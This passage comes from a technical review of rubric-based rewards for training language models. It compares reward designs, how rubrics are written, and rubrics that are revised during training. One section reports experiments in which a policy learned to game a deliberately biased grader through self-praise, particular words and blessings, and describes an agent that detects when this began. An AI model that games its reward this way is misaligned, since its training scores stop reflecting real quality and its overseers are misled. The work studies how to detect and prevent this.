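- C: +1.24
- D: -0.98

B no longer ranks above D, but training now discourages an answer that gives the safe dose without an explanation as strongly as one that gives a dangerous dose. To distinguish them, a developer would have to apply the gate only to the dose. Yu and colleagues' experiments compare the whole method with a verifiable reward, so they do not show how much the gate contributed.

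The strictest way to reward an answer using a rubric is to give it 1 if it meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. He and colleagues trained a model with this reward, and it scored 58.1% on AdvancedIF, against 53.6% with a reward equal to the share of criteria met. The test favours the strict reward because it also counts an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion. But on instructions carried over from earlier turns of a conversation, the model trained on the share of criteria met scored higher, at 64.4% against 56.4%.

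A strict gate also gives up partial credit, so GRPO learns nothing from a prompt on which no answer meets every criterion. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, keep some partial credit by using several levels. Their policy writes small web applications. An application with an invalid format or faulty source code earns 0, and one that would fail when it runs earns 0.1. An application that passes these checks earns

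$$R=0.2+0.8\,(1-P),$$

where $P$ is the total penalty for the rubric requirements it violates, capped just below 1. A working application therefore always beats a broken one, however many requirements it misses. The trained model passed 41.25% of the tasks in MiniAppBench, a test of web applications, compared with 26.85% before reinforcement learning. Part of the gain may come from another feature of the method. When an answer scores below its group's average, Jin and colleagues apply up to three times the usual update to the code that caused a failure.

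Mehta and Chen's office experiments give more direct evidence. The version trained with a gate broke fewer rules afterwards than the version trained without one. But the two versions had also practised different tasks, so the difference may not be due to the gate.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues leave the rubric and the grader unchanged but ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. They grade all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. A policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary to satisfy a criterion about organisation then earns credit for the summary only at steps where that criterion is kept.

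Suppose criterion $k$ contributes $c_k$ points to an answer's lead over the group average, and the program drops each criterion independently with probability $f$. The lead then has

$$\text{mean}=(1-f)\sum_k c_k,\qquad \text{variance}=f(1-f)\sum_k c_k^2.$$

Dropping criteria shrinks every expected lead by the same factor, though GRPO's normalisation largely cancels this shrinkage. It also adds noise, especially when a lead depends on few criteria. At $f=0.5$, a five-point lead that depends on one criterion has a standard deviation of 2.5, while the same lead spread evenly over five criteria has a standard deviation of 1.1. The policy therefore gets a less reliable reward for exploiting a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

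With about half the criteria dropped, Claude's average score between steps 400 and 600 rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on HealthBench Hard and from 50.4% to 57.4% on ResearchQA. The best scores during training changed less, from 31.2% to 31.5% and from 67.5% to 69.8%. On both tests, stopping ordinary training at its peak would therefore have given a higher score than the late average with dropout. Dropout is most useful to a developer who cannot tell when the peak has passed. The team ran each condition once, and the smallest policy gained nothing in medicine when half the criteria were dropped.

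*RubricArmor* criticizes remedies that act during training because dropping criteria does not correct faulty ones. Its method repairs the rubrics before training begins.

### Planting a bias in the grader

It is difficult to study reward hacking in ordinary training because nobody knows all of a grader's biases or exactly when a policy begins to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by adding a known bias. Their system, CHERRL, uses the reward

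$$r=r_{\text{rubric}}+\alpha b,$$

where $r_{\text{rubric}}$ is an ordinary rubric score, and $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 if it does not. The team set $\alpha$ to 0.5 in the main experiments. The feature was the use of particular words, a blessing, praise of the answer itself or a particular format. Because the two parts of the reward are separate, the researchers can see when the policy starts to pursue the bonus instead of the rubric score.

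They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of bias and dataset. The exceptions were blessings on VerInstruct and the special format on HealthBench, perhaps because the policy rarely produced those features by chance.

Wang and colleagues examined the first 60 steps, before any hacking, to explain why some biases took longer to exploit. They divided the odds that a good answer had the rewarded feature by the odds that a poor answer had it. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. The last column shows the score after training, on IFBench for the VerInstruct runs and on HealthBench for the others. Training without a planted bias gave scores of 33.3 on IFBench and 47.4 on HealthBench.

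| Training data | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |

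On both datasets, hacking began sooner when the odds ratio was higher. A feature that often accompanies good answers becomes more common as the policy improves, so the policy encounters the bonus earlier. There were only six runs, but the order stayed the same when the team changed the size of the bonus. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) has the related aim of predicting, before training, which weaknesses in a judge a policy will exploit.

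Self-praise appeared last but did the most harm, leaving both policies below their untrained scores of 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. But on Arena-Hard, the VerInstruct policy that learned to praise itself scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3. A comparison by a model judge could therefore fail to show any of the damage.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that uses training logs to find when hacking began. It receives the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers to find a feature that has spread, then narrows down when that began. The best version's estimates differed from the reference step by an average of 20 steps, while a simpler monitor that examined each step in isolation failed to detect the hacking in three of the six runs. Since all six runs contained hacking, this comparison does not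 measure false alarms. The agent leaves the reward unchanged, so a developer still has to correct the fault and train again.

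## Whether models can write rubrics as well as experts

Some faults in rubric training come from the criteria rather than the grader. A rubric may reward only what an answer includes, or pack several requirements into one criterion. To fix these faults, someone has to write better rubrics, and training takes thousands of them.

Researchers disagree about whether models can write rubrics as well as experts. Some see expert writing as the limiting factor. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *ResearchRubrics* that automated expansion of criteria cannot replace expert curation. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) find in *RubricBench* that poor model-written rubrics limit rubric-based judging and that extra computation does not fix this.

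Others think a capable model with good source material can do most of the rubric writing. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat reliance on experts as an obstacle and generate their rubrics without experts. Gunjal and colleagues take a middle position. They used model-written rubrics for training but think rubrics written without any expert input still miss subtle criteria in fields such as medicine.

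### What expert writing takes

Three benchmarks from late 2025 describe in detail how experts wrote their rubrics. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals in law and finance, who wrote 1,100 tasks with 19,356 criteria. The lawyers had law degrees, and the finance writers had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. The writers gave each criterion a level of importance, then a weight between -10 and 10.

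A second expert edited each rubric, and an automated check looked for breaches of the writing rules. Finally, an independent expert marked each criterion as justified or not, and 93.9% were accepted. The average rubric has nearly 18 criteria, so about one per rubric failed this last check.

PRBench requires each criterion to test exactly one thing. Yet in one of its published examples, about a bank's cash reserves, an answer meets a 10-point criterion only if it names four separate steps. Expert authorship and review therefore do not remove this fault, which matters because graders often give undeserved credit when an answer meets only part of such a criterion.

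In *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), 38 writers in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting spent 10 to 20 hours on each task. They devised the prompt, wrote 15 to 60 criteria with a reason for each, and graded three models' answers. They could not use language models at any stage. Reviewers judged that 41.4% of the criteria needed improvement, so even specialists' first drafts needed a lot of correction. The paper reports that the writers' pay often exceeded the hourly pay of full-time jobs in the same fields, but does not give the rate.

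*ResearchRubrics* covers requests for long research reports on subjects from business planning to history. One person drafted each prompt and its criteria, a second revised them with the first until both were satisfied, and a third made final changes. The benchmark took more than 2,800 hours to build, or about 28 per prompt. Sharma and colleagues use "expert" to mean someone with a strong scientific or technical background who knows the subject, not a specialist in each topic.

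| | PRBench | ProfBench | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,100 | 80 | 101 |
| Criteria | 19,356 | about 2,450 | 2,593 |
| Criteria per prompt | 18 | 31 | 26 |
| Hours per prompt | not published | 10 to 20 | about 28 |

At 10 to 20 hours per prompt, a training set of 20,000 prompts would take 200,000 to 400,000 hours. At 28 hours per prompt, it would take about 550,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for nearly 280 people. None of the three papers gives a total cost, but at an illustrative $100 an hour it would be $20 million to $55 million.

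Most training sets would need less time than this. The hours include writing the prompts and, for ProfBench, marking answers. The tasks are also unusually demanding. ProfBench prompts are two or three paragraphs long, while the medical questions that Gunjal and colleagues used average 45 words and 7.5 criteria each. The benchmark writers spent roughly 20 to 65 minutes per criterion. At that pace, the 155,000 criteria in the medical training set would take 50,000 to 170,000 hours, still far beyond most research budgets.

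A developer may also need fewer prompts. Surge AI's researchers improved a small model with about 900 prompts and expert-written criteria. At 10 to 28 hours per prompt, a set of that size would take 9,000 to 25,000 hours. A large company could afford to pay for that work, especially if it reused the rubrics for several models.

Once a rubric exists, models can apply it fairly well in these fields, so the dispute is mainly about writing the rubrics. Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and several models grade answers to 101 tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.603 compared with 0.589.

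### What a model can write from

The cheapest way to get a rubric is to show a model the prompt and ask it for criteria. But whoever writes a rubric has to know what a correct answer contains. For example, a model would have to solve a chemistry problem to write the ProfBench criterion that requires the answer to give the pH of a mixture as 9.05, give or take 0.05, at the point where a base has neutralised both of its acids.

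In 2025, GPT-5 earned only 65.9% of the available score on ProfBench. If it had written the rubrics unaided, it would probably have left out or misstated some of the facts it missed in its answers. Newer models know more, but the same limit applies to any question the rubric writer cannot answer, and a policy also has much to learn on such questions.

A reference answer gives the model the missing facts, which is why Gunjal and colleagues used one. Other methods give the author different material:

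- **Failures of sample answers.** The RLCF checklists came from this method. Replacing them with checklists written from the prompt alone lowered FollowBench hard satisfaction from 75.3 to 72.8.
- **Preferred and rejected answers.** Liu and colleagues asked a model for criteria that explained people's choices.
- **Published surveys.** ResearchQA, which *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* describes, has 21,400 questions in 75 research fields. Many of its criteria come from review papers by experts. Others come from a model's own knowledge or check the citations.
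- **Other rubrics.** *RubricRAG* (2026) searches for existing rubrics on similar questions and gives them to the model that writes the new one.

Three of these methods still depend on human judgment or expertise, but they reuse work that people have already done. ResearchQA, the clearest example, has more questions than the 20,000 in the calculation above and draws on reviews that experts wrote for other readers. Reusing reviews works only in fields with a large published literature, and a review may contain little about what a particular user needs.

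A reference answer from another model has a different risk, because the rubric may favour that model's way of answering. Wang and colleagues point to DeepResearch Bench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro produced both the criteria and the reference answers. That model was by far the best performer, scoring above 48.5 on each of four measures for which Wang and colleagues give a maximum of 50. They attribute this to bias. In training, a biased rubric would reward the policy for imitating the model that wrote the rubric, even where a different answer would serve the user equally well.

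### RubricHub

Li and colleagues, a team led by researchers at the carmaker Li Auto, combined several of these ideas to write rubrics for about 110,000 prompts. They call the method coarse-to-fine because it starts with general requirements and then adds harder ones:

1. A model reads the prompt, a reference answer and a set of principles for good rubrics, such as testing one thing per criterion. It then writes a draft.
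2. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, produce drafts in this way. A model merges them, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts.
3. A model compares two high-scoring answers and adds criteria that separate an excellent answer from an exceptional one. "Is the code correct?" might lead to a further criterion about unusual inputs and running time.

The second step should reduce the bias towards a single author, though models trained on similar text may share blind spots. The third step resembles the refinement in *Chasing the Tail*, but it adds criteria without rewriting or deleting any. The finished rubrics average more than 30 criteria for medicine and writing. Even Qwen3-235B earned only about 60% of the available score, so models still have room to improve.

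The team first fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 30,000 answers from GPT-5.1, each the best of six for its prompt according to the rubric. They then ran reinforcement learning with the rubric reward separately for medicine, science, writing, chat and instruction following.

The model's HealthBench score rose from 22.8 to 69.3, above the 67.2 reported for GPT-5. That is high for a model with 14 billion parameters, but it had dedicated medical training, while GPT-5 is a general-purpose model. Part of the gain also came from imitating GPT-5.1's answers. With reinforcement learning alone, the score was 66.2.

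Li and colleagues then repeated the reinforcement learning with simpler versions of the rubrics. LLMEval-Med, the other test in the table, is a set of real clinical questions.

| How the team produced the rubrics | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 alone, with no special method | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With principles and a reference answer | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| With drafts from several models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
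| With criteria from comparing strong answers | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Each step improved scores on both tests, but the simplest rubrics alone raised the HealthBench score by 38.1 points, or 88% of the full gain from reinforcement learning. Much of that rise might have occurred with any reasonable reward, because the base model had no instruction training. Qwen's own finished version of the model scored 46.7 without extended reasoning.

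The choice of grader mattered about as much as the method of writing rubrics. Replacing the 120-billion-parameter grader with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 60.3, while replacing the full rubric-writing method with GPT-5.1 alone lowered it to 60.9. A developer with a limited budget might gain as much from a better grader as from better rubrics.

Li and colleagues also rewrote the rubrics for the questions in Gunjal and colleagues' training sets. A policy trained with the original medical rubrics scored 47.7 on HealthBench, and one trained with the new rubrics scored 62.1. Li and colleagues credit their method, but the new rubrics also came from newer models and had more criteria. Training with rubrics written by GPT-5.1 alone, without the method, produced almost the same score, although on RubricHub's own questions. Most of the improvement may therefore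 have come from using a more capable model to write the rubrics.

Training with only positive criteria gave a HealthBench score of 66.2, compared with 63.2 when the rubrics also penalized mistakes. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the grader, which is less accurate on negative criteria. But Mahmoud and colleagues found that training on criteria that mostly reward answers for what they include made answers longer and less accurate overall. HealthBench scores may not reflect this problem because the benchmark also gives most of its weight to what answers include. Removing penalties could therefore raise the score while making the answers worse.

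The benefit of the rubric reward was least clear in creative writing. In the paper's table, the 14-billion-parameter policy scored 66.9 on CreateWriting-V3 after fine-tuning on selected answers, but only 62.9 after reinforcement learning alone. This contradicts the paper's claim that reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning in every domain. Using both methods gave 70.4, still below GPT-4.1's 79.0.

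None of these experiments used physicians' rubrics for training. They show that some model-written rubrics are better than others, but not how any of them compare with expert-written ones.

### Physicians' rubrics in training

Gunjal and colleagues made that comparison directly in their experiment with HealthBench prompts. They also tried six models as authors without a reference answer.

| Author of the rubrics | Reference answer | HealthBench score |
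|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | yes | 35.9% |
| Physicians | | 34.8% |
| GPT-4o | no | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | no | 32.7% |
| Qwen-72B-Instruct | no | 32.7% |
| o3-mini | no | 32.4% |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | no | 31.9% |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | no | 31.1% |

Training with rubrics written by the model given a reference answer led to a score 1.1 points higher than training with physicians' rubrics. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the result is no evidence that the physicians' rubrics were better for training.

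Without a reference answer, most models' rubrics fell two to four points behind the physicians' rubrics. GPT-4o's were only 0.6 points behind, which weakens the paper's conclusion that expert guidance is crucial. A judge that gave an overall score using a reference answer reached 31.7%, so a poor rubric may add little for a developer who has good reference answers.

Who writes the rubric makes little difference compared with having one at all. A plain overall-score judge gave 23.9%. Rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter model raised that by 8.0 points, and rubrics from physicians raised it by 10.9.

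Some details of the experiment could have hidden an advantage of the physicians' rubrics. The grader, GPT-4o-mini, makes many grading errors. It also read the whole rubric and gave one rating, so it could ignore or reinterpret individual criteria. But the test used physicians' rubrics, which should have favoured the policy trained on physicians' rubrics.

The model still relied on expert knowledge, because it wrote its criteria from reference answers such as HealthBench's ideal answers, which clinicians had approved. Using a model for this step could save a great deal of time if doctors find it easier to write or approve an answer than to list and weight everything it should contain. Gunjal and colleagues did not measure how long either task takes.

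### Human rubrics on hard pairs

*RubricBench* gives the strongest evidence in favor of human-written rubrics. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers from existing tests of reward models, each labeled with a human preference. Zhang and colleagues kept pairs that were likely to mislead a judge. In some, the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, better formatted or more confident in tone. In others, the prompt had many requirements, or the reasoning contained at least two errors.

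Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two versions, keeping only the criteria they agreed on. The rubrics have 2 to 10 yes/no criteria, usually 4 to 6, and include requirements that the prompt only implies. For example, a walking tour for elderly visitors needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the user does not ask for them.

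On these pairs, three preference reward models were right 47% to 50% of the time, about the same as guessing. GPT-4o-mini, comparing the answers without a rubric, was right only 40.2% of the time. Systems that wrote their own rubrics reached about 58%. Changing only the criteria, by using human rubrics instead, raised accuracy further. Zhang and colleagues put the gap at 27%, which would be a large gain whether it means percentage points (bringing accuracy to about 85%) or a relative increase (about 74%).

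The paper also reports that using more computation for judging kept helping with human-written rubrics but soon stopped with model-written ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that models check explicit instructions well but fail to work out what the user has left unsaid. *ResearchRubrics* found a similar weakness in research agents, with 45% to 50% of their failures coming from missing unstated requirements or failing to combine information from several sources. A model that misses an unstated need when answering a question may also miss it when writing the rubric.

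The comparison slightly favored the human rubrics, though. Two writers and a reviewer worked on each one, and the team tested some of the rubrics on other models' answers to check that the criteria separated good answers from bad ones. The competing systems generated their rubrics from the instruction alone. Some of the gap may therefore come from the review, which a group of models could also attempt. In RubricHub, merging drafts from several models raised the HealthBench score after training by 1.2 points.

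### Why the results differ

The two studies differ in the material that the model had, the difficulty of the cases and the way they measured success.

| Study | Model's material | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | prompt and reference answer | HealthBench score after training | model ahead by 1.1 points |
| Gunjal and colleagues | prompt alone | HealthBench score after training | physicians ahead by 0.6 to 3.7 points |
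| RubricBench | prompt alone | accuracy on selected pairs | people ahead by 27% |

In both studies, human-written rubrics outperform model-written ones when the model sees only the prompt. The model catches up only when it has a reference answer. The results therefore don't directly conflict when the model is given the same material, though they still differ on how large the human advantage is.

Difficulty probably explains part of it. *RubricBench* kept pairs that mislead judges, while a policy in training also produces many pairs that are easy to tell apart. Suppose 10% of the comparisons in training were as hard as those in the benchmark, human rubrics were 27 points more accurate on them, and the two kinds of rubric were equally accurate on the rest. Human rubrics would then be only 2.7 points more accurate overall. The 10% is invented, but the example shows how a large gap on selected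 cases could have a small effect on training.

The hard cases may matter more as the models being trained improve. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that scored about 35% on HealthBench, so it still had many obvious faults to correct. A stronger model already meets the obvious criteria and learns mainly from the subtle differences that *RubricBench* tests. Nobody has yet compared human-written and model-written rubrics for training such a model.

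The choice of measure matters too. *RubricBench* defines a score for how closely a model's rubric matches the human one. Suppose the human rubric has five criteria and the model's has eight, of which four match three of the human ones. Recall is then 3/5, and the "hallucination rate" is 4/8, because half of the model's criteria match nothing in the human rubric. The score combines recall $R$ with the share of matching criteria $P$:

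$$F_1=\frac{2RP}{R+P}=\frac{2\times 0.6\times 0.5}{0.6+0.5}\approx 0.55.$$

This treats the human rubric as complete, so a sensible criterion that the annotators did not think of counts as a hallucination, just like an invented one.

*Rubricon* (2026) uses a more practical measure. It scores the same answers with expert rubrics and with generated ones, on HealthBench and three other benchmarks, and checks how well the two rankings agree. Rubrics with different wording count as equivalent if they rank the answers the same way. This suits GRPO, which learns only from how answers to the same prompt compare. But agreement with an expert ranking is useful only if that ranking is right, and in JudgmentBench lawyers using expert rubrics ranked answers little better than chance. *Rubricon* reviewed many sets of expert rubrics for quality before choosing its benchmarks and excluded many of them.

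### When a model edits an expert's criteria

A cheaper compromise would be for experts to write short criteria and for a model to expand them. Sharma and colleagues tested this on their research rubrics by having a language model rewrite each criterion with added qualifications and examples, then measuring how well a model grader agreed with nine human annotators. The scores below are macro-F1 for met/not met verdicts, where 1 is perfect agreement.

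| Answers from | Original criteria | Expanded by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.721 | 0.528 |

Agreement fell by 19 to 22 points. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the rewriting changed the meaning or emphasis of the criteria. If so, the grader and the annotators were partly judging different requirements, and the result shows how easily a model distorts an expert's intention when rewriting criteria, but not that a model would write bad criteria from the prompt or a reference answer.

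By contrast, agreement rose by 1 to 3 points when the experts' own criteria included a few short examples in brackets, such as the name of a relevant study or policy. The length of a criterion therefore matters less than whether the additions keep to what its author meant.

A model can also draft the rubric and leave the decisions to experts. Chen and colleagues treat this as a separate way of building rubrics, alongside expert and automated writing. Sharma and colleagues warn that a draft may anchor reviewers' judgment and lead them to accept it too readily, so they had people write every criterion from scratch. They did not measure the size of this effect, which would have to be weighed against the hours that model drafting saves.

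### Use in released models

Baichuan-M2's developers combined the two approaches by training a model to write medical rubrics, using examples based on clinicians' choices. The clinicians' work therefore shaped many more rubrics than they could have written themselves.

Li and colleagues also cite the technical reports for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, two large Chinese models, as evidence that rubrics help judge open-ended answers. This suggests that developers of general-purpose models are also interested in rubrics, but it does not show how much of the rubric writing they leave to models.

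## Rewriting the criteria while the model trains

A rubric written before training covers only the answers that its author, whether a physician or a model, could foresee. Training then changes the answers, and the rubric may no longer fit them. Several research groups therefore have a model add, replace or adjust criteria during training in response to the policy's latest answers. They hope to keep the reward informative and to rely less on experts. The method also gives models more control over what counts as a good answer.

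### How a fixed rubric wears out

Suppose that, late in training, the policy writes four new answers to the sodium bicarbonate question. All four meet every positive criterion and warn about overcorrection, so each scores 22/22 and GRPO gets no training signal from them. One of them, answer H, also recommends a second drug that would harm the patient, but no criterion covers it. A developer could replace the saturated 5-point criterion about the formula with one that requires an answer to recommend no harmful extra treatment.

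| Answer | Old score | Old advantage | New score | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 22/22 | 0 | 22/22 | +0.58 |
| F | 22/22 | 0 | 22/22 | +0.58 |
| G | 22/22 | 0 | 22/22 | +0.58 |
| H | 22/22 | 0 | 17/22 | -1.73 |

The new criterion restores the training signal and directs it at the new fault. But the policy no longer gets any reward for applying the formula, so it could stop applying it.

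Individual criteria saturate, meaning every answer in a group meets them, long before all the answers tie on total score. If each of eight answers meets a criterion with probability $p$, independently of the others, all eight meet it with probability $p^8$. This is 0.4% when $p$ is 0.5, 43% when it is 0.9 and 92% when it is 0.99. With seven such criteria, the chance that all eight answers earn full marks is 0.3% when $p$ is 0.9 and 57% when it is 0.99. When most criteria have saturated but total scores still differ, the few criteria that still vary determine the whole update, along with any grading errors on them.

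Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, measured how often the signal disappears because every answer in a group gets the same reward. They alternated on a fixed schedule between training Qwen3-8B as the policy and as the rubric writer. On 100 test prompts, 27% to 32% of groups had identical rewards up to step 800, and 44% did at step 1,000. Regularly retraining the rubric writer was therefore not enough to keep the signal. Some of these groups may have tied because the answers had become alike, in which case no rubric could have separated them.

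Fixed rubrics also miss new faults and strengths in a model's answers. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question asking how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility gets the same score as one that usefully explains that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

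### New criteria from old and new answers

Rezaei and colleagues' method, OnlineRubrics, keeps the original rubric and adds criteria to it at every training step:

1. The current policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and a comparison model writes eight more. The comparison model is either the policy before training or the policy from the previous step.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in eight pairs. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. Its instructions require each criterion to come from one of the answers, not from its own knowledge.
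3. The model merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. GPT-4.1-mini grades the answers on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

The paper justifies this with a bound. Let $g_U$ be the update under the true reward, $g_R$ the update under the current rubric, and $I$ the set of criteria that the rubric lacks. Then

$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\sum_{k\in I}|w_k|.$$

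The less weight the missing criteria carry, the lower the upper limit on how far the update can be from the ideal one. This bound assumes that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, that the rubric already has the right weights and that the grader makes no mistakes. It doesn't cover the harm from adding a criterion that is not part of true quality, which is the main risk when a model writes new ones.

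The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on 1,500 general prompts and on 1,864 science and mathematics prompts, all with human-written rubrics. The first and fourth columns of the table show scores on held-out prompts with human-written rubrics only.

| Reward | General rubrics | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Expert rubrics | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 55.4 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 33.6 | 34.7 |
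| Overall score | 58.8 | 26.9 | 51.0 | 36.7 | 34.5 |
| Model-written rubric | 58.8 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 37.1 | 36.6 |
| Human-written rubric | 61.0 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| The same plus a fixed list | 59.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 39.7 | 36.6 |
| The same plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 40.9 | 33.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, initial model | 62.7 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 41.4 | 37.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, previous step | 63.2 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 41.5 | 38.1 |

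OnlineRubrics beat the fixed human-written rubrics in every column of the results table, usually by two to four points. Its largest gain on a public test was in AlpacaEval's uncorrected win rate, which rose from 46.4% to 54.0% or 55.0%, depending on the comparison model. After correction for answer length, the lead was only 3.5 or 2.4 points, so longer answers probably explain much of the uncorrected gain. The 1.9-point lead on GPQA-Diamond, the test least open to a grader's bias, amounts to about four of its 198 questions.

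Comparing answers when writing criteria mattered most outside the training distribution. Training on criteria drawn from single answers worked about as well on the held-out general rubrics, but it lowered the GPQA-Diamond score below the untrained model's. Criteria written from only one answer may require incidental features of that answer.

### Research reports and retrieved documents

Criteria for grading research reports must cover facts that may be unknown to both the policy and the rubric writer. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gets these facts from web searches. Before training, the system searches for each question, and GPT-4.1 writes initial criteria from the retrieved documents. The system keeps these criteria throughout training while adding and removing others.

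At each step, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's reports, the sources they drew on and the existing criteria. It then writes new positive criteria that reward strengths or relevant facts that have just appeared in the reports, and new negative criteria that penalise bad behaviour, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look accurate. GPT-4.1-mini scores each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion.

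To limit the number of added criteria, the system deletes any on which all reports score the same, ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps only the highest. A yes/no criterion ranks highest when half the reports meet it. A criterion that four of eight reports meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one that a single report fails has 0.33. When there are too many criteria to keep, the system could therefore drop one that detects a rare but dangerous error and keep one that detects a common difference in layout.

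The resulting 8-billion-parameter model averaged 65.6 on four tests of long reports, compared with 64.9 for OpenAI Deep Research. Before reinforcement learning, it had averaged 53.9 after fine-tuning on examples GPT-5 wrote. Most of the 11.7-point gain came without changing the criteria. When Shao and colleagues trained with only the initial search-based criteria, the average over three of the tests was at most 2 points lower than with changing criteria, though the gap widened as training went on.

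In a shorter experiment with fixed rubrics, the average score was 56.7 when the criteria came from a web search and 55.6 when they came from the rubric writer's own knowledge. Using one general rubric for all prompts gave 54.8, almost the same as no reinforcement learning. Retrieving documents raised the average by about one point, at least over 500 steps.

The researchers also used Qwen3-8B, the model they had started from, as both rubric writer and grader. After 1,000 steps, the policy averaged 58.3, against 59.6 with the GPT models. A strong outside model is thus not essential at this stage, although the policy had already learned from GPT-5. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher training reward did not always mean better test scores, so the reward was not a reliable measure of progress even with a changing rubric.

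### Desired qualities or observed flaws

*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes as little of the rubric as possible. A criterion can be replaced only if all eight answers in a group earn full marks on it. GPT-5.4 compares the answers for differences in quality that the other criteria miss, then replaces up to three of these saturated criteria. Qwen3.7-Plus grades the same answers on the new criteria, and GRPO uses the revised scores immediately. The new rubric is used the next time that prompt comes up.

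The task was to write video scripts, which can satisfy a request in many ways. In one group, all eight scripts included every element the user asked for. The replacement criterion was whether the plot made causal sense. One script kept full marks because its ending explained the earlier clues. Another scored zero because its ghost turned out to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

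Tian and colleagues compared replacement criteria that reward a desired quality with ones that penalise an observed flaw. Both kinds have positive weights, and a flaw criterion gives full marks when the flaw is absent. They trained Qwen3-4B on each kind and on a mixture, then had GPT-5.4 use twelve fixed measures to score scripts for 596 new requests. The trained models' scores are averages over four training runs, which makes them more reliable than most results in this field.

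| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 63.66 |
| Fixed rubric for each request | 71.98 |
| Fixed rubric for each type of video | 72.81 |
| Method adapted from DR Tulu | 70.37 |
| Replacements reward desired qualities | 73.96 |
| Replacements reward and penalise | 74.63 |
| Replacements penalise observed flaws | 75.80 |

Penalising flaws improved on the result with fixed rubrics for each request by 3.82 points, nearly twice the gain from rewarding desired qualities. It also maintained a useful training signal more reliably. New flaw criteria restored differences in score between responses 78.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for desired qualities, and fewer of them later became saturated again (24.5% against 34.1%).

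This result seems to conflict with earlier experiments, in which pitfall criteria made no difference or lowered HealthBench scores. But those pitfalls were written before training, based on guesses about what the policy would get wrong, whereas GPT-5.4 could identify flaws in the policy's current answers. Wording each criterion so that full marks mean the flaw is absent may also have avoided the confusion that negative weights cause in grading. Most fixed rubrics mainly reward what an answer includes, so flaw criteria add a check for problems that those rubrics lack.

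The policy's later scripts still met most of the requirements that RARE had removed. The gains outside video scripts were smaller. On WritingBench, where scores range from 1 to 10, the untrained model scored 8.22, the policy trained with fixed rubrics 8.26 and the RARE policy 8.34.

### Matching the criteria to the policy's ability

A criterion that every answer fails is as useless to GRPO as one that every answer meets. RARE leaves criteria that every answer fails alone because they may describe something the policy still has to learn. CoCA, the system from Zhang and colleagues, whose formula for the rubric reward appeared earlier, makes them easier instead. It first tests what the policy can do with help. The policy writes four answers from the prompt alone and four with the rubric in view, and the grader sorts the criteria by which answers meet them. An answer meets a pitfall criterion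 if it avoids the mistake.

| Type of criterion | Prompt alone | With the rubric in view | What CoCA does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated | all meet it | all meet it | makes it stricter |
| Too hard | none meet it | none meet it | makes it easier |
| Learnable | none meet it | at least one meets it | teaches the policy to meet it unaided |
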